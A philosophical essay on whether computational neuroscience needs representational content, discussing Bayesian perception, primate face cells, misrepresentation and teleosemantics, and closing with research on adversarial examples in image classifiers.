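Researchers can sometimes find a Bayesian model for results that at first look like counterexamples. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier. If people's estimates moved towards a prior that larger things weigh more, the larger one would feel heavier. Rescorla reports that a later model explains the illusion using estimates of the objects' relative densities. That model may be correct, but success after the fact is less impressive when researchers are free to look for another prior or variable.

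Even when the brain takes reliability into account, it may not calculate any variances. Ernst and Banks suggested that one group of cells might respond to the seen height and another to the felt height, with each cell responding most strongly to a particular height. If the brain multiplied the two patterns of activity, the product's peak would be closer to the peak of the sharper pattern. A blurred image would flatten the visual pattern, so touch would automatically count for more.

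An instrumentalist could say that this mechanism only imitates an inference, while Rescorla could say that the spread of activity encodes the variance, because his realism leaves open how the brain stores probabilities. Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain stores them in the number of spikes that cells fire, or by drawing random samples, but Rescorla wrote in 2024 that no single theory was yet well confirmed. If so many mechanisms count as encoding a probability, realists need a more definite claim to distinguish their view from instrumentalism.

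One such claim is that the prior is a separate state, which can change while other parts of the process stay the same and which affects every task that depends on it. The retraining experiment supports this claim for light direction, because experience in one task changed responses in another. A table that only paired each image with a shape would not explain this transfer.

Some recent work has softened the dispute. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Inference and Consciousness* describes the Bayesian programme that Rescorla defends as "methodological rather than doctrinal", so researchers can take Bayesian models as a starting point without yet accepting everything they posit. Kirchhoff's 2025 argument about idealization applies here too. Calculating an exact posterior can take more time and memory than any brain has, so an exact model will often be false of the brain. Rescorla accepts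 this and claims only that the best models are approximately true.

Rescorla and Egan also disagree about whether Bayesian models describe inner states. He quotes her as writing in 2020 that they carry "no commitment to internal states or structures". He is right that this doesn't fit models in which a prior and a likelihood act together to produce a posterior. But Egan doesn't need the claim, because as a realist about vehicles she can accept that the prior is a real inner state. The argument from changing priors supports the existence of that state without establishing that it is about light.

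In a 2026 review of Egan's book, Orlandi says that realists will ask why a mathematical description captures how a system works, and will answer that the system's vehicles really have content. The retraining experiment suggests another answer for the prior on light. When sight and touch conflict, experience adjusts the visual system to the lighting around it. A Bayesian model with a prior suited to that lighting then predicts what people see because it describes how the adjusted system would respond.

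## Face cells that compute the same function over different features

Egan says that computational theories distinguish inner states by the functions they compute. A theory that distinguished two kinds of state even though both computed the same function would be a counterexample. Heemskerk thinks neuroscientists already have such a theory, for cells in the monkey brain that respond to faces.

These cells lie in the inferotemporal cortex, a large region that primates use to recognise objects. It contains several *face patches*, where many cells fire more for faces than for other things. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, recorded from 205 such cells in two macaques while the monkeys looked at pictures of human faces. Of these, 106 were in the middle patches, ML and MF, and 99 were in AM, a patch further forward that seems to be the last stage of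 face processing in the region.

### Describing a face with fifty numbers

Chang and Tsao started with photographs of 200 people facing the camera. They marked 58 landmarks on each photograph, such as points around the eyes and mouth, and used the positions of these points to describe the face's *shape*. Software then warped each photograph until its landmarks were in the average positions. The remaining differences between the photographs, such as skin tone, were differences in *appearance*.

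Each landmark has two coordinates, so describing a shape required 116 numbers. Appearance required more than 17,000, one for each pixel. To shorten these lists, Chang and Tsao used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that account for most of the variation between faces. They kept 25 combinations for shape and 25 for appearance. The main shape combination, for example, includes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Fifty numbers were then enough to describe a face, and software could turn any such list back into a picture. Chang and Tsao made 2,000 artificial faces this way and showed each one several times, for 150 milliseconds at a time.

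To find out which features drove a cell, they averaged all the faces, giving each face a weight equal to the number of spikes it produced. Suppose there are only two dimensions and four faces:

| Face | Spikes |
| --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 8 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 5 |
| (0, −1) | 5 |

The weighted average is ((8 − 2)/20, (5 − 5)/20) = (0.3, 0). The cell's *preferred axis* therefore runs along the first dimension, and changes in the second don't affect its response. The real cells responded significantly to an average of about six of the 50 dimensions.

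A cell's firing depended on the *dot product* of the face and the cell's axis. To calculate a dot product, one multiplies each number in one list by the corresponding number in the other and adds the results. Suppose that a face has four numbers, of which the first two describe shape and the last two appearance. For the face (2, 1, 3, 0), two cells might give these results:

| Cell | Axis | Dot product |
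| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape cell | (1, 2, 0, 0) | 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4 |
| Appearance cell | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 0 + 0 + 6 + 0 = 6 |

Most cells in ML and MF responded more to shape, and most in AM responded more to appearance. Heemskerk's article reverses this in places. A real cell also has a baseline firing rate, so *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* gives the response as r = **c**·**f** + c₀, where **c** is the axis, **f** is the face and c₀ is a constant.

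The shape cell gives the same result, 4, for the face (0, 2, 3, 0), even though that face has a different shape. Chang and Tsao tested this kind of prediction by designing faces for individual cells in AM. Some looked very different from each other but had the same dot product with the cell's axis. Across those faces, the cells' responses varied only 8.5 per cent as much as they did along the preferred axis. This is strong evidence against the idea that each cell responds to a face's resemblance to one person.

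### Rebuilding the faces

Many faces can produce the same response in a single cell, but the responses of several cells together can narrow down which face it is. If x and y are a face's two shape numbers, the shape cell's response of 4 means that x + 2y = 4. If another cell has the axis (1, 0, 0, 0) and its response is 2, then x is 2 and y is 1.

Real responses are noisy, so Chang and Tsao used linear regression to estimate the features from the responses. They fitted it to 1,999 of the faces and predicted the 50 feature values of the one they had left out. The reconstructed faces strongly resembled the originals. When they compared a prediction with 40 faces, the correct face was the closest match about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent by chance.

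Seventy-eight people also judged which of two faces looked more like a reconstruction. They chose correctly 88 per cent of the time when the other face was random, and 70 per cent when it was the closest match to the reconstruction among 39 wrong faces.

### One function or two?

Heemskerk argues that both kinds of cell compute a dot product, so the function can't distinguish them. Chang and Tsao wrote that the patches differ in their axes and "not in the coding scheme". Location doesn't distinguish the cells either, because each area contains some of both kinds. Heemskerk concludes that the researchers distinguish them by content, with some cells representing shape and others appearance.

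But dot products with different fixed axes are different functions. The two cells in the example give 4 and 6 for the same face, and a function can't have two values for one argument. Similarly, a till that adds 20 per cent tax and a till that adds 5 per cent both multiply the price, but they charge £12 and £10.50 for the same £10 item. The cells would compute the same function if the axis were a second input, but in Chang and Tsao's model a cell's axis stays the same whichever face appears.

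Heemskerk anticipates this reply and concedes that a fine-grained description might treat the two dot products as different functions. But he says that no mathematical principle determines the numbers in a cell's axis. Researchers obtained them by observing how the cell responded to features of faces. If we leave those features out, he thinks, the numbers look arbitrary and do little to explain how anyone recognises a face.

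The lack of a mathematical principle doesn't support his argument. No such principle determines that a till adds rather than multiplies, or that the weights in the simplified version of Marr's filter are 1, −2 and 1. People have to examine a device to find out which function it computes, but the function is still mathematical.

Heemskerk is right, though, that the axes explain little until we know what their entries measure. If we list the four features in reverse order, the shape cell's axis changes from (1, 2, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 2, 1), which is the appearance cell's axis in the original order. Considered separately, the two cells differ only in how we label their inputs. When both cells are in the same brain and receive the same list of features, no relabelling makes them alike. The mathematics therefore shows that they are different cells, but not which of them deals with shape. We need a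 fact about the world outside the cells to know that, though it may not have to be about content.

### A change to the system itself

Heemskerk accepts Egan's requirement that content be essential. He takes this to mean that changing the content must change the system itself, which he defines as changing either what the system does with respect to some capacity or how it does it. Marr's filter seems to fail this test, since it works the same way in an eye or an ear.

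To show that the face cells pass, Heemskerk imagines that all faces become as flat as a mannequin's but each gives off a particular sound. The cells that used to respond to shape now respond to sound, and later stages in the brain can use this information. If the animal can no longer recognise faces, what its brain does has changed. If it still can, its brain must be using a different strategy, and scientists would have to revise their theory.

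But the animal could succeed without changing its strategy after the signals reach the cells. Suppose the sounds affect the cells' inputs exactly as shapes used to, so that a face that produced the input (2, 1, 3, 0) still does. The shape cell again gives 4, and everything later in the brain happens as before. The cell's axis is still (1, 2, 0, 0), although Heemskerk says the function must change because sounds now define that axis. Scientists would only need to revise their account of how the outside world affects the inputs. Egan's theory proper already includes such an account, so the need to revise it doesn't show that content is essential.

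If the animal does stop recognising faces, Egan can explain that causally as well. The sounds do not affect the later stages of processing the way the shapes did.

### What the brain can decode

Heemskerk has a better argument against Egan's claim that theorists choose contents to suit their purposes. Neuroscientists often try to find out what brain activity represents by decoding information from it. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) calls the inference behind this practice the "decoder's dictum": if researchers can decode information from a pattern of activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. But researchers may be able to decode more than the brain can. Heemskerk therefore follows Lee de-Wit and colleagues in requiring that the rest of the brain be able to decode a state's content.

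In one of Heemskerk's examples, a cell fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells that receive its signal treat any rate above 50 as 50. An experimenter with an electrode can tell the two colours apart, but the difference in firing rate has no effect on the rest of the brain. Heemskerk adds a similar limit on inputs, since a state can't represent a feature that the system can't detect.

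These limits hold whatever anyone wants to explain, and they exclude some contents that Egan would leave to the theorist's choice. Heemskerk suggests that a toad may be able to decode the presence of little black dots but not of flies, even though it needs flies. He applies the same standard to ordinary descriptions of face cells. Chang and Tsao gave an exact technical definition of "shape" but not of "face", so Heemskerk agrees with Egan that talk of these cells representing *faces* is only a gloss.

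The reconstructions don't show that the brain decodes shape. A computer did the decoding, using responses that Chang and Tsao had recorded from different cells at different times. As they point out, a brain would have to use cells that were firing simultaneously. The monkeys also received juice for keeping their eyes on a spot, not for recognising anyone. In a commentary on the paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) reject the claim that it had "cracked the code" behind the recognition of individual faces. Heemskerk himself calls the brain's use of this decoding strategy a hypothesis that needs further testing. Researchers could test it by disrupting the shape cells while a monkey matches faces and checking whether it starts to confuse faces that differ only in shape.

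More recent experiments suggest that decoding the cells is harder than it looked in 2017. Chang and Tsao counted all the spikes a cell fired between 50 and 300 milliseconds after a face appeared. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, divided the response into much shorter periods. They showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, and for each cell calculated one axis from its responses to faces and another from its responses to the other objects.

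Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, a cell's axis for faces was similar to its axis for other objects. At about 100 milliseconds, the axis for faces changed abruptly, while the axis for objects stayed the same. In ML, 62 per cent of the cells clearly reversed their preference along the two main dimensions. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a switch from detecting faces to telling them apart. The results show that a face cell has no single fixed axis. They don't refute the division between shape and appearance, because Shi and colleagues took their dimensions from an artificial network trained to recognise objects.

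So the same firing rate can correspond to different features at 80 milliseconds and at 140. An experimenter can allow for this by tracking the time since the picture appeared. By Heemskerk's standard, the features count as content at both times only if later stages in the brain also adjust for the change. One can still reply that the cells compute different functions, but each function now depends on the time since the picture appeared and on whether it shows a face.

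### Does the ecological component already cover the features?

Even if further experiments show that the brain decodes shape, Egan could say that the facts about which features drive a cell belong to the ecological component of the theory. Heemskerk replies that this component consists of reliable correlations, and that there are too many of them. Faces usually appear with hands, for example, but hands play no part in recognising a face. He thinks content is more specific, because encoding and decoding pick out the features that the brain uses.

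Egan can rule out hands as the feature a shape cell responds to without appealing to cognitive content. Changing the hands of a person in a picture, but not their face, would not affect the cell, while raising the eyes might. Chang and Tsao's artificial faces were well suited to this kind of comparison because the researchers could vary shape and appearance independently. In her reply to Mace and Roskies, Egan put the causal relation between a feature and a cell's activity in the theory proper. She could also include the effects of that activity on later cells, since these are causal too.

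Heemskerk could answer that these causal relations make it true that the cell represents shape. His case against Egan would then depend on whether encoding and decoding determine a content, rather than on two cells computing the same function. Encoding and decoding seem to leave at least one choice open. The monkeys saw flat pictures, so a cell might represent the shape of a picture or the shape of the face in it. Stretching a photograph sideways moves the landmarks apart without widening the person's face. A cell that responds to the change is correct if it represents the picture's shape but mistaken if it represents the face's, and the cells that receive its signal respond in the same way on either interpretation. Heemskerk regards any remaining indeterminacy as harmless if the competing descriptions describe the same phenomenon. Here they do not, because only one of them implies that the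 monkey's brain has made a mistake.

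## Error and misrepresentation

It matters whether the monkey's brain has made a mistake, because many philosophers treat the capacity to be wrong as the defining feature of representation. In a passage that Egan quotes, Fred Dretske says that "the power to misrepresent" helps to define the kind of representation he is interested in. He argues that a system's ability to get things right amounts to something like meaning only if the system can also get things wrong.

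Tree rings, like smoke, can't be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that a tree may add no ring in a very bad season. If a forester then misjudges the tree's age, only the forester has made a mistake.

It is hard to explain misrepresentation by causes alone. Suppose that an inner state means "dog" because dogs cause it. A fox seen at dusk may cause it too, and we would say that the person has mistaken the fox for a dog. But since foxes also cause the state, the theory gives no reason to deny that it means "dog or fox", in which case the person made no mistake. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. One might count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even in good light a dog acts on the brain through a pattern on the retina, so the state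 might mean the pattern. The theory would also have to explain why the state still means "dog" at dusk, when the mistake happens.

Egan agrees that a state can misrepresent only if it has a definite content. But on her view the gloss supplies that content, so the gloss also helps determine what counts as a mistake.

### Four reaches for a cup

A person can miss when reaching for an object because the brain fails to compute its usual function. Egan mentions a mechanism that gets a vector sum wrong because it overheats or is exposed to a harmful substance. But the person can also miss when the brain has computed the function correctly.

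In the earlier example of reaching, the hand was at (10, 5) and the cup at (30, 20), so the correct displacement was (20, 15). Now suppose the person can't see their hand while it moves and wears prism glasses that make the cup look 5 cm further to the right. The brain places the cup at (35, 20) and correctly computes (25, 15). Suppose also that a fault in the mechanism sometimes makes the first number in the computed displacement too small by 5.

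| | Subtraction correct | First number 5 too small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ordinary sight** | (20, 15): the hand reaches the cup | (15, 15): the hand stops 5 cm to the left |
| **Prism glasses** | (25, 15): the hand stops 5 cm to the right | (20, 15): the hand reaches the cup |

In the last case the two errors cancel. The output (20, 15) is the wrong difference for the positions the brain is working with, but it is the correct displacement from the hand to the cup. A single state can therefore have incorrect mathematical content and correct cognitive content.

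This case also conflicts with one of Egan's descriptions of misrepresentation. In 2014 she wrote that we attribute misrepresentation to a device that does its usual mathematical task but fails at the cognitive task. That fits the person who wears prisms and misses the cup, but not the person whose errors cancel, because they succeed in grasping it. Their brain still represents the cup in the wrong place. If they pointed at it with the other hand, and the mechanism for that hand had no fault, they would point 5 cm too far to the right.

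Egan gives a better rule in her précis, that a run counts as a mistake if something other than the normal conditions caused the state. Here, the state that normally occurs with a cup at (35, 20) has occurred with one at (30, 20), so the visual state is mistaken whether or not the hand reaches the cup.

Calling something a miscalculation requires a standard too. A mechanism that *always* made the first number 5 too small would be correctly computing a slightly different function. Egan can say that a fault is a departure from what the mechanism normally does, but this is harder to apply to people who wear prism glasses for a while. After enough reaches they start to hit the target again, which moves them from the bottom left of the table to the bottom right. When they take the glasses off, they miss on the other side for a time, which moves them to the top right.

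The brain may make this correction by changing its estimate of where the cup or the hand is. If it changes the subtraction instead, the supposed fault is what the task required. A neuroscientist could then say either that the mechanism now computes a new function or that it usefully miscomputes the old one. We could not tell from the numbers alone which description is better.

### The Ames room, the shadow and the pellet

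Egan's main examples of misrepresentation resemble the case of the person who wears prisms and misses. One is the Ames room, which has slanting walls but looks rectangular from a particular viewing point. If two people of the same height stand in its far corners, one 3 metres from the viewer and the other 6 metres away, the image of the more distant person is half as tall. Because the corners look equally far away, that person looks half as tall as the other.

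Egan says that the light in an Ames room is distorted. More exactly, the room is shaped so that the viewer receives the same pattern of light as from an ordinary room. The visual system computes its usual function, but here the result is not enough for the viewer to see what is where. The theory proper can explain this failure, because the facts about ordinary rooms that make the computation useful do not hold in an Ames room.

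She adds that if such a room were someone's normal environment, their inner states wouldn't help them see, and theorists might assign those states no cognitive content. A visitor would then misperceive the room, but a lifelong resident would not. Rival theories that base content on past success have much the same odd-sounding consequence, because the resident has no past success.

Egan treats the shadow that produces EDGE in dim light the same way. But we can count that run as accurate without the interplanetary textbook, because Egan also says that in Marr's theory EDGE can represent a change in illumination, and a shadow is a change in illumination.

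The three descriptions of the frog's state agree about some snaps and disagree about others.

| What causes the state | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fly | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| A small edible beetle | mistaken | accurate | accurate |
| A pellet | mistaken | mistaken | accurate |
| An electrode, with nothing in view | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

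For Egan, the content assigned to the frog's representation depends on what a biologist wants to explain. Two biologists who disagreed about whether the frog made a mistake when it snapped at the pellet would still agree about the pellet, the tongue and what ended up in the frog's stomach.

### Is the mistake the frog's or the biologist's?

A realist will object that the animal is mistaken, not whoever describes it, as in the example of the frog and the drifting seed.

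Egan's best reply is to separate the frog's failure from the claim that its inner state was false. The frog got no food and the usual cause of its state was missing, whether or not anyone describes those facts. A biologist's purposes affect which content they assign to the state, but once they have assigned it, the state's accuracy depends on the world. Similarly, a train can be late or early only relative to a timetable or expectation, but given one, the arrival time determines which it is. A train that arrives at 10.05 is late if it was due at 10.00 and early if it was due at 10.10.

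The reply is convincing for a frog that keeps snapping at pellets, but less so for people wearing prism glasses, because their brains respond to the misses. When the hand lands too far right, the next reach tends to go further left, and this correction doesn't depend on a psychologist judging which reaches were mistakes.

Egan can describe the correction as a causal loop, as she could with the goldfish whose eye-control circuit adjusts when images slip across the retina. A measurable gap between hand and cup drives the loop. Reaching therefore has a standard of success that doesn't come from a gloss, and Egan can include it in the theory proper. But the gap doesn't show which inner state was false. The brain could miss by the same 5 cm because it misplaced the cup, misplaced the hand or got the subtraction wrong. The deflationist can therefore accept that the miss is an objective failure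 and still deny that it gives a particular state a determinate content.

### Larger mistakes and larger misses

In a 2017 passage that Facchin quotes, Egan says that miscalculating the difference vector is "a perfectly good explanation" of why a hand overshoots a cup. Facchin replies that such an explanation has to cover a whole pattern of misses. The more the computed vector exceeds the correct one, the further the hand overshoots. If only one component is too large, the hand goes too far in that component's direction, and if the vector is too small, the hand falls short.

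With the cup at a displacement of (20, 15), an output of (25, 15) sends the hand 5 cm too far right, and (30, 15) sends it 10 cm too far right. An output of (20, 10) leaves it 5 cm short in the forward direction. If nothing corrects the movement on the way,

miss = computed vector − actual displacement.

The equation covers the misses caused by prisms as well as those caused by miscalculation. Facchin accepts that mathematical content could explain a pattern like this one, and argues that it does not explain the errors of neural networks that misclassify images. But a realist could also use the reaching case against Egan, because if adding 5 to a component moves the hand 5 cm further, that component appears to stand for a distance.

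A deflationist can explain the pattern by how the arm responds. The state labelled 25 moves the hand 25 cm to the right, the state labelled 30 moves it 30 cm, and so on. These movements and the cup's position determine the size and direction of each miss. Facchin observes that mathematical contents correspond one to one with types of vehicle, so any pattern among the contents is also a pattern among the vehicles. He means this as a criticism, because it leaves the contents with little to explain. But a deflationist who already treats the numbers as labels for positions in a causal structure can accept it.

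Facchin credits a reviewer with the further objection that getting the square root of 75 wrong doesn't explain why someone failed to grasp a cup, unless the 75 is something like an estimate of depth. But if it is, it is hard to see why the person is not really representing depth.

The objection is right that a number alone can't explain what a hand does. Something has to connect the state with the hand and the cup, but that connection can be causal. If the state labelled with the wrong answer determines how far the arm extends, the error explains the miss. A neuroscientist could test whether the state has this effect by stimulating the cells and measuring the movement.

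This still leaves the question why such a connection shouldn't count as representing a distance. The deflationist's strongest answer is that it is compatible with several contents. When the person in prism glasses computes (25, 15), that state could represent

- where the cup is relative to the hand, in which case it is false;
- how far the hand is about to move, in which case it is true;
- the difference between the places where the brain has put the cup and the hand, in which case it is also true.

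The explanation of the miss is the same each time. The glasses bent the light, the brain located the cup 5 cm too far right, and the arm reached there. If we can change the verdict from false to true without changing the explanation, the verdict does not explain the miss.

A realist would say the state is about the cup, because the reach succeeds only if the vector matches the cup's real position. This argument relies on what the state is supposed to do, which is the idea behind teleological theories of content.

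### Can a state's function make it false?

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, so we can say that it has failed. Teleological theories explain mistaken thoughts similarly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories derive the norms of content from "functional norms", which their defenders regard as descriptive rather than prescriptive.

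Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* summarizes Ruth Millikan's version, one of the best known, as roughly the view that a descriptive representation represents the state of affairs it depends on to fulfil its function. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. If the state's function is to get the frog fed, it represents food, and the snap at the pellet is a mistake whether or not anyone studies frogs. Likewise, if the difference vector's function is to bring the hand to the cup, (25, 15) is false when the cup is only 20 cm to the right.

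This also offers a solution to the disjunction problem. A pellet can cause the frog's state without being part of what the state represents, because pellets did not help frogs survive. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says that teleological theories explain how error is possible better than other naturalistic accounts do.

The philosopher Josefa Toribio treats distinguishing malfunction from misrepresentation as a key problem for biological accounts of meaning. The person with the faulty subtraction has a malfunction, while the person in prism glasses has a healthy brain that misrepresents where the cup is. Toribio also distinguishes "mindless misrepresentation", in which the system works properly but isn't responsible for the error, from a fuller kind she calls "cognitive error". The frog's snap at a pellet would presumably be mindless.

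The duplicate rat showed one problem with basing content on history. Roloff describes another common objection, that the theory seems unable to account for contents that had no relevance in our evolutionary past. For example, people reach for coffee cups, which no early primate did. This objection is not decisive here, because learning can also give a state a function, as in Shea's theory.

Indeterminacy is a more serious difficulty. Egan points out that teleological theorists have variously said that the frog's state has the function of indicating flies, food, or small dark moving things. These answers differ on which snaps are mistakes. Suppose a toad snaps at a strip of cardboard moving like a worm. The snap is a mistake on Shea's approach, because cardboard is not nutritious, but not on Neander's, because the cardboard is a moving wormlike thing. So even theorists who base content on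 function and agree that error is a fact about the animal can disagree about whether the toad has made an error.

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that no existing account solves the problem and proposes an "explanation-based" teleosemantics instead. Egan would probably ask, as she asked Shea, whether the choice of explanation depends on what the theorist wants to know. She also doubts that a state's evolutionary function is always the right thing to cite because, as she told Matthen, it may not help someone who wants to know how a mechanism works now.

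A teleological theorist doesn't have to settle every case. When an electrode makes the frog snap at nothing, the frog's state is mistaken whether it means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". A realist can say that the frog is definitely wrong in this case and that the pellet case is borderline. Egan can reply that the state is mistaken only if it has content, and that the electrode and the empty air explain the wasted snap without appeal to content. But as long as a biologist chooses among these three contents, their purposes affect only how they describe the mistake, not whether there is one.

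## Whether a trained network's known function explains its behaviour

Facchin uses trained artificial neural networks to argue against Egan's claim that a function and some facts about the environment are enough to explain an ability. If the claim were true, these networks should be easy to explain, because engineers have every number in them on file, whereas biologists have to work hard to find out what goes on in a frog's brain. Facchin argues that the networks are not easy to explain, and his counterexample is a kind of mistake made by image classifiers, which are networks that assign labels such as "ostrich" to pictures.

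### Having the formula and understanding the function

A network multiplies its list of inputs by a table of numbers, called a *weight matrix*, and then applies a simple nonlinear rule to each result. A common rule replaces negative numbers with 0. A small network with two inputs, two units in the middle and one output might compute

h = max(0, W₁x), y = W₂h,

where the rows of W₁ are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and W₂ is (1, 1). If the inputs are 7 and 9, the first row gives 7 − 9 = −2 and the second gives −7 + 9 = 2. The rule turns these into 0 and 2, so the output is 2. If the inputs are 9 and 7, the output is 2 again.

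Someone could use this formula to calculate any output without noticing that the network computes |x₁ − x₂|, the distance between two numbers. For Egan, a function-theoretic characterization requires recognising a familiar function such as this one.

We can know which function a network computes without knowing which algorithm it uses. Another network might have three middle units, with the values max(0, x₁ − x₂), x₁ and x₂, and output weights of 2, −1 and 1. For 7 and 9 it gives 0 − 7 + 9 = 2, and for 9 and 7 it gives 4 − 9 + 7 = 2. As long as the inputs are not negative, it computes the same function as the first network, but with different weights and steps.

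A network may also compute a function that nobody recognises. Suppose we change the rows of W₁ to (1.3, −0.8) and (−0.6, 1.1), and W₂ to (0.9, 1.2). The inputs 7 and 9 now give 8.55. We know this function as exactly as the first one, but it has no name and nobody had a use for it before. Trained networks are usually like this, on a much larger scale. One of the first networks in which researchers studied Facchin's kind of mistake had about a billion adjustable numbers.

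### Pictures that fool several networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier give it a chosen wrong label. If x is the picture and r is the change, their search tried to make

c|r| + loss(x + r, wrong label)

as low as possible. The first term penalises large changes, and the second falls as the classifier becomes more confident of the wrong label. They adjusted the constant c to find a small change that worked. They succeeded with every network and every picture they tried. One classifier labelled a whole series of altered photographs "ostrich", although the average change was only 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers call such pictures *adversarial examples*.

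Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether images altered to fool one network would fool another. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits in half. They trained networks A and B, which had different numbers of units, on the first half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the second. Each network mislabelled about 2 per cent of ordinary test images. They then altered the test images to fool A and gave them to all three networks.

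| Test images | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered as little as possible to fool A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same alterations, enlarged | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise as large as the enlarged alterations | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Random noise had almost no effect, so the networks must share some more specific weakness. (The table counts errors, and doesn't show whether B and C gave the same wrong labels as A.)

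Facchin points out that nobody had predicted such mistakes from the function classifiers compute. He adds that networks with different weights have different mathematical contents, so these contents can't explain why the networks make the same mistakes. He also thinks that the explanations researchers have since proposed rely on cognitive content.

The argument about weights misapplies Egan's notion of mathematical content. The weights help determine which function a network computes, but they are not among that function's arguments or values. The two networks that compute |x₁ − x₂| have different weights, yet their inputs and outputs have the same mathematical contents. Likewise, if A and B both label the same 3 as an 8, their inputs stand for the same list of numbers and their outputs for the same label. It is still a good question why two networks that differ so much internally make the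 same mistake.

Egan might look for the answer in the ecological component. Facchin doubts that it can help, because he thinks changing the training images doesn't affect which alterations fool a network. But C made fewer than half as many errors as B on the enlarged alterations, and Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the alterations became considerably less effective. Both halves also came from the same collection of digits, so all three networks had the same environment in the relevant sense. That could partly explain why they share mistakes.

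### Faint patterns that go with cats

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) developed an explanation of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a *feature* as any function from pictures to numbers. Suppose y is 1 if picture x shows a cat and −1 if it shows a dog. A feature f is *useful* if the average of y × f(x) is above 0. It is *robust* if that average stays above 0 even when someone alters every picture, within a fixed limit, to make y × f(x) as low as possible.

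To use invented numbers, a feature that depends on ear shape might average 0.6, which small alterations can reduce to 0.4. One that depends on a faint texture might average 0.8, which small alterations can reduce to −0.7. People would not notice the texture, but a network trained only to be accurate will use it.

To test the idea, they took a standard collection of photographs in ten classes and altered each one so that a trained classifier put it in another class. They relabelled each photograph with that class and trained a new network on the relabelled set. Every label in this set looked wrong to a person. Yet the new network correctly labelled 63.3 per cent of ordinary test photographs, compared with 10 per cent by chance and 95.3 per cent for a network trained normally.

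In that version, they chose each wrong class at random. In another, every photograph of one class got the same wrong label, so all the dogs, for example, might be labelled "cats". A network that learned from the visible shapes would label ordinary dogs as cats and do worse than chance. The new network was right 43.7 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that the alterations contained patterns that are associated with the classes in ordinary photographs.

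Networks trained on similar photographs would probably pick up the same faint patterns, which would explain why one alteration can fool several of them. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs. The designs that learned more from these photographs were also fooled more often by the original classifier's adversarial examples.

The explanation probably doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the faint patterns are useful enough to count as real features.

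Facchin sees cognitive content in this explanation because the definition of a feature is meant to capture the everyday idea of one (such as being furry), and because the limit on alterations depends on what people find similar. But the definition uses only functions, labels and averages over pictures. The correlation between certain textures and cats in photographs is a fact about the environment, which Egan can put in the ecological component. Human judgements of similarity are relevant because we call the new label a mistake only if we think the picture still shows the same thing. These judgements help to define what needs explaining, as everyday descriptions of seeing do for human vision.

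Facchin's other example is *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, by the psychologists Zhou and Firestone (2019). In eight experiments with five sets of images, they asked people which label a machine had given each image. People tended to choose the machine's label over the alternatives, even for patterns that other researchers had called "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". According to Facchin, Zhou and Firestone suggest that people can distinguish looking *like* a tiger, as a plush toy does, from looking to *be* a tiger, and that the networks can't.

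This sounds like an explanation in terms of content, but one can also state it as a fact about the available outputs. A classifier that has the label "tiger" but no label for things that resemble tigers can't label a toy tiger differently from a real one. The suggestion fits toys and strange patterns better than the altered photographs of 2013, in which people can't see anything that looks like an ostrich.

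### Predicting the alteration from the weights

More recent explanations describe what happens inside the network. Many researchers assume that a network stores each feature as a direction in the space formed by the numbers at some layer. A layer of 100 numbers has room for only 100 directions at right angles to each other, but it can store more than 100 features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called *superposition*.

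Suppose a layer stores 100 features at right angles to one another, and training adds another that points equally along all of them, so that it overlaps with each by 0.1. An ordinary picture contains few features. If two of the old ones are present at a strength of 1, they add only 0.2 to the reading for the new one. But someone who raises all 100 by just 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks that had to find which of several groups of inputs had the largest total. The networks had to pass the information through a layer with fewer numbers than there were groups. The researchers proved that the most effective way to turn one answer into another is to change the inputs in proportion to

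Wᵀ(t − s).

Here W is the matrix that maps the inputs to the narrow layer, and s and t are the directions the network uses to read off the original answer and the wrong one. So anyone with the weights can calculate the best alteration in advance.

They then used a standard search to find alterations that fooled the networks and compared them with the calculated ones. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0, the match was 0.97 for six groups compressed into two numbers and 0.92 for 90 groups compressed into 30. When the layer was wide enough for every group to have a direction at right angles to the others, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

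This also helps with Facchin's puzzle about networks that have different weights and make the same mistakes. Suppose one network stores two features in the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), while another stores them in the directions (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). All the coordinates differ, but the second pair is the first pair rotated by 90 degrees, and the overlap is 0.6 in both. Stevinson and colleagues prove that networks related by such a rotation have the same best alterations.

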